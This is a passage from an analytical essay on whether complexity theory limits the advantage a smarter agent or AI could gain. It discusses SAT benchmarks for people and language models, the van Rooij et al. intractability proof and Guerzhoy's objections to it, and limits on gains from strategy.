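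Recognising an easy family of instances can remove the exponential growth in running time. With the pigeonhole formulas, a solver that places the pigeons in order can handle 19 holes if it has time for 10¹⁸ conflicts, and 21 holes if it has a thousand times as long. A program that recognises the problem and counts the pigeons and holes can handle millions of holes, far more than the first solver could with any feasible amount of extra hardware.

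Inferring that a smarter agent can handle only slightly larger instances from the fact that no agent solves NP-hard problems efficiently requires assuming that both agents use the same method. A general theorem can't support that assumption, because it doesn't cover methods that work only on some instances. Whether a smarter agent would find better methods is an empirical question. Others can also copy a method once they know about it, so an agent keeps its lead only by keeping its methods secret or finding new ones faster than others copy them.

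### People and language models on hard instances

People working without a computer also find some instances much harder than others. Juan Pablo Franco, Peter Bossaerts, Carsten Murawski and colleagues gave volunteers small instances of SAT, the travelling salesman problem and the knapsack problem. They reported in 2022 that measures of an instance's hardness, including how close it was to the threshold between solvable and unsolvable, predicted how long people took and how often they were right. So human reasoning seems to show a pattern similar to the one Cheeseman and colleagues found in backtracking programs.

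People do surprisingly well when they only need a good answer. In experiments where volunteers draw a round trip through points on a page, their tours are usually within about 10 per cent of the shortest. The time they take grows roughly in proportion to the number of points, at least up to 120. They presumably rely on the overall shape of the layout. A desktop computer proved a tour of 383 mountain peaks optimal, which no unaided person could do, but a person's tour might have been only a tenth longer.

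Language models that have to reason through a formula in text also do worse as it gets larger. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 models on random 3-SAT formulas. Most models classified nearly every formula as satisfiable. On formulas with 75 variables, they therefore scored almost perfectly at 3.5 clauses per variable, where nearly all formulas have solutions, and close to zero at 5 or more, where almost none do.

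The test therefore uses pairs of formulas. One formula in each pair is unsatisfiable, and the other is a copy with small edits, such as negating one literal or deleting a clause, that make it satisfiable. A model got credit only if it classified both correctly. A model that always answers "satisfiable" scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.25. GPT-5 scored 0.79 with 25 variables. With 50 variables it scored 0.35, and only about 20 per cent of its runs finished. Models not designed for long reasoning typically scored below 0.2 with 25 or more variables.

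GPT-5 still did well on 2-SAT, which is in P, when the formulas had 50 variables. Zhang and colleagues also translated their 3-SAT formulas into problems about graphs and packing boxes. Most models gave the same answer to both versions more than 80 per cent of the time, so the notation was probably not the main obstacle.

GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may do better, but even a large improvement would leave them far behind an ordinary solver on this task. The researchers checked the answers with MiniSat, a CDCL solver from the 2000s, which easily solved formulas of up to 140 variables. A language model that can run programs could call MiniSat, and so could a person with a laptop, so neither would need to be good at carrying out a long search unaided. They would still need to notice that their problem can be written as a formula, write it correctly and choose a suitable solver,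 skills the experiment didn't test.

### From larger instances to larger rewards

Even if a smarter agent could solve only slightly larger instances, its advantage might be large. Gwern points out that a horse can win a race by a fraction of a second, and that a delivery company with a profit margin of a few per cent would gain a great deal from routes that are 1 or 2 per cent cheaper. Small advantages can also add up. In 2016 the strongest chess program had a rating of about 3,358, compared with a peak of about 2,882 for Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the strongest human player in history. The difference implies an expected score of 94 per cent per game. If that were the chance of winning each game, the program would win 99.8 per cent of five-game matches. But not every reward depends on beating a rival, and small advantages don't always accumulate. A scheduling rule that saves 0.7 per cent of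 a company's computing resources brings no gain beyond that saving, and competitors may soon have a similar rule. The size of an advantage therefore depends on the situation, and complexity theory doesn't measure it.

### Whether learning human-level cognition is intractable

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) also argue from complexity theory that AI developers can't even reach the human level in the foreseeable future. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, they claim to prove that creating a system with human-like cognition is intractable. They infer that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", however impressive it looks.

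They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build such a system by machine learning under ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations, and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. From these she must find a program, no longer than some limit K, that chooses a human-like behaviour slightly more often than chance. The margin must be at least 1/nᵈ, where n is the number of bits needed to describe a situation and d is a constant. She only has to succeed with a probability of at least some fraction of the same form.

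The proof starts from a problem that Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022. The input consists of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, with a guarantee that either a short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true.

Encryption shows why these cases are hard to tell apart. Suppose each string's label is one bit of its encrypted form under a secret key. A short program that contains the key can predict every label, but to anyone without the key, the labels look like coin tosses.

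Suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient method that always worked. One could give it the labelled strings as if they were situations and behaviours, then test the resulting program on new strings. If the program did noticeably better than chance, the labels would be predictable. If no program did so after enough attempts, the labels would almost certainly be random. This would solve Hirahara's problem efficiently, so under standard assumptions no such method exists.

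Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, accepts most of this reasoning but denies that it applies to human behaviour. The proof requires Dr Ingenia's method to work on any examples that a computer can generate efficiently, including encrypted bits, but she only needs it to work on examples of what people do. Those examples are highly structured. A person's chess moves, for instance, obey the rules of chess.

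Guerzhoy points out that the proof would work equally well if human behaviour were replaced with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It would then "prove" that no program can learn to classify those photographs, which neural networks had learned to do by 2012. It would also "prove" that no program can learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. Guerzhoy compares the mistake to calling one SAT instance intractable because SAT is NP-complete, when the instance might have only two literals per clause.

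Van Rooij and colleagues describe their result as a lower bound on the real difficulty, because they gave Dr Ingenia perfect data and a very easy target. But they also made her task harder by requiring a method that works on every source of examples. Without a proof that human behaviour is as hard to learn as the worst of these sources, the result isn't a lower bound on the difficulty of her actual task.

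People can encrypt messages by hand, so human behaviour includes some of the hard examples, and one might try to repair the proof on that basis. Guerzhoy replies that a program that has never seen the key obviously can't predict the encrypted message, and that this failure isn't interesting. Another person without the key couldn't predict it either. Learning may become much easier if the training data include the intermediate steps that people write down, or code for the algorithm they follow.

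Learning methods also make assumptions about their data. The networks that first succeeded on ImageNet assumed that nearby pixels belong together and that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Those assumptions suit photographs very well but would be useless for encrypted bits. Perhaps no one will find assumptions that suit human cognition equally well, but the proof doesn't show this. Guerzhoy also doesn't claim to have proved that learning human-level cognition is tractable.

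Guerzhoy later added an argument from evolution in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026). A physical process on Earth produced creatures with human-level language. If producing them were intractable, he writes, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. This argument is weaker than his objection to the proof. Evolution took billions of years across a whole planet, and it didn't learn from recorded examples of human behaviour. A single success also can't show how the required computation grows with the size of the problem. But the argument does make it harder to believe that every route to human-level cognition requires an astronomical amount of computation.

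### Strategy, opponents and undiscovered structure

A sceptic can drop the general theorems and argue instead that AI's largest gains came under unusually favourable conditions. Agents that wrote specialised SAT solvers had many instances of each kind, could measure progress by timing the solvers, and had a separate program to check every answer. A government deciding whether to sign a treaty has none of these advantages. It faces that decision once, may not know for years whether it chose well, and will never see what would have happened otherwise.

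Human reactions are also hard to predict. One reader of *10 quick takes about AGI* objected that a planner can't even be certain which people will notice its plan, let alone how they will respond. This limit doesn't involve NP-hardness, but it can similarly make a large advantage yield only a small gain. If small errors in a forecast double every week, information a thousand times as precise makes the forecast useful for only ten more weeks.

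These are good reasons to expect smaller gains in strategy than in SAT solving. But people lack feedback and foresight too, so the difficulty doesn't show that a smarter agent would have little advantage over them. It mainly makes the advantage hard to measure. People can also check parts of most large plans, such as whether a program works or whether supplies will arrive on time. And an agent that can't predict something may be able to control it. For example, a manufacturer that can't forecast the price of steel can lock in a price with a long-term contract.

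The same forum post answers a reader who suspected that intelligence eventually comes down to trying out possibilities. Engineers design engines and processors without testing every combination of parts, although someone who didn't know this might have guessed that a modern processor would take an impossible amount of trial and error to design. Another reader suggested that an AI might need some experiments but far fewer than people do, and pointed to machine-learning systems that already reduce the number of experiments in drug and materials research. Both replies are plausible, but the processor example is limited because it covers only designs that people managed to complete, and doesn't show how many other useful designs are out of reach.

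Opponents pose a different problem because they can choose hard instances. Hiding an instance's structure can take little computation, as the slowdown on scrambled circuit formulas showed. Cryptographers generate instances designed to be infeasible to solve without a secret key.

Outside cryptography, it is harder to make a problem difficult only for an opponent. A chess player can steer the game into a complicated position, but then has to play that position too, and human players still lose to chess programs. A company can encrypt its plans, but it can't disguise everything it does, because its factories, suppliers and customers have to be able to work with it. An opponent who chooses the instances can therefore reduce a smarter agent's advantage in some places, especially where secrets are involved, but can't remove it everywhere.

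Finally, people may already have found most of the useful structure. The agents that wrote specialised solvers mostly used known algorithms. Experts have worked on routing, scheduling and chip design for decades because small improvements are worth a lot of money, so the remaining gains there may be modest.

Recent discoveries in mathematics suggest that people can miss structure even after years of expert attention. AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis 27 years after it was proposed, and one found a symmetry in HAWK that expert reviewers had missed. Neither discovery shows that much practical structure remains to be found.

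Most practical problems have also received much less attention than 3-SAT or a proposed encryption standard. A hospital with an unusual rota or a small manufacturer with an awkward production line has probably never had a solver written for it. An agent could gain a lot there by applying known methods that nobody has had time to apply. But the hospital could hire the same agent for a few dozen dollars, and the hospital's managers would then have the advantage.
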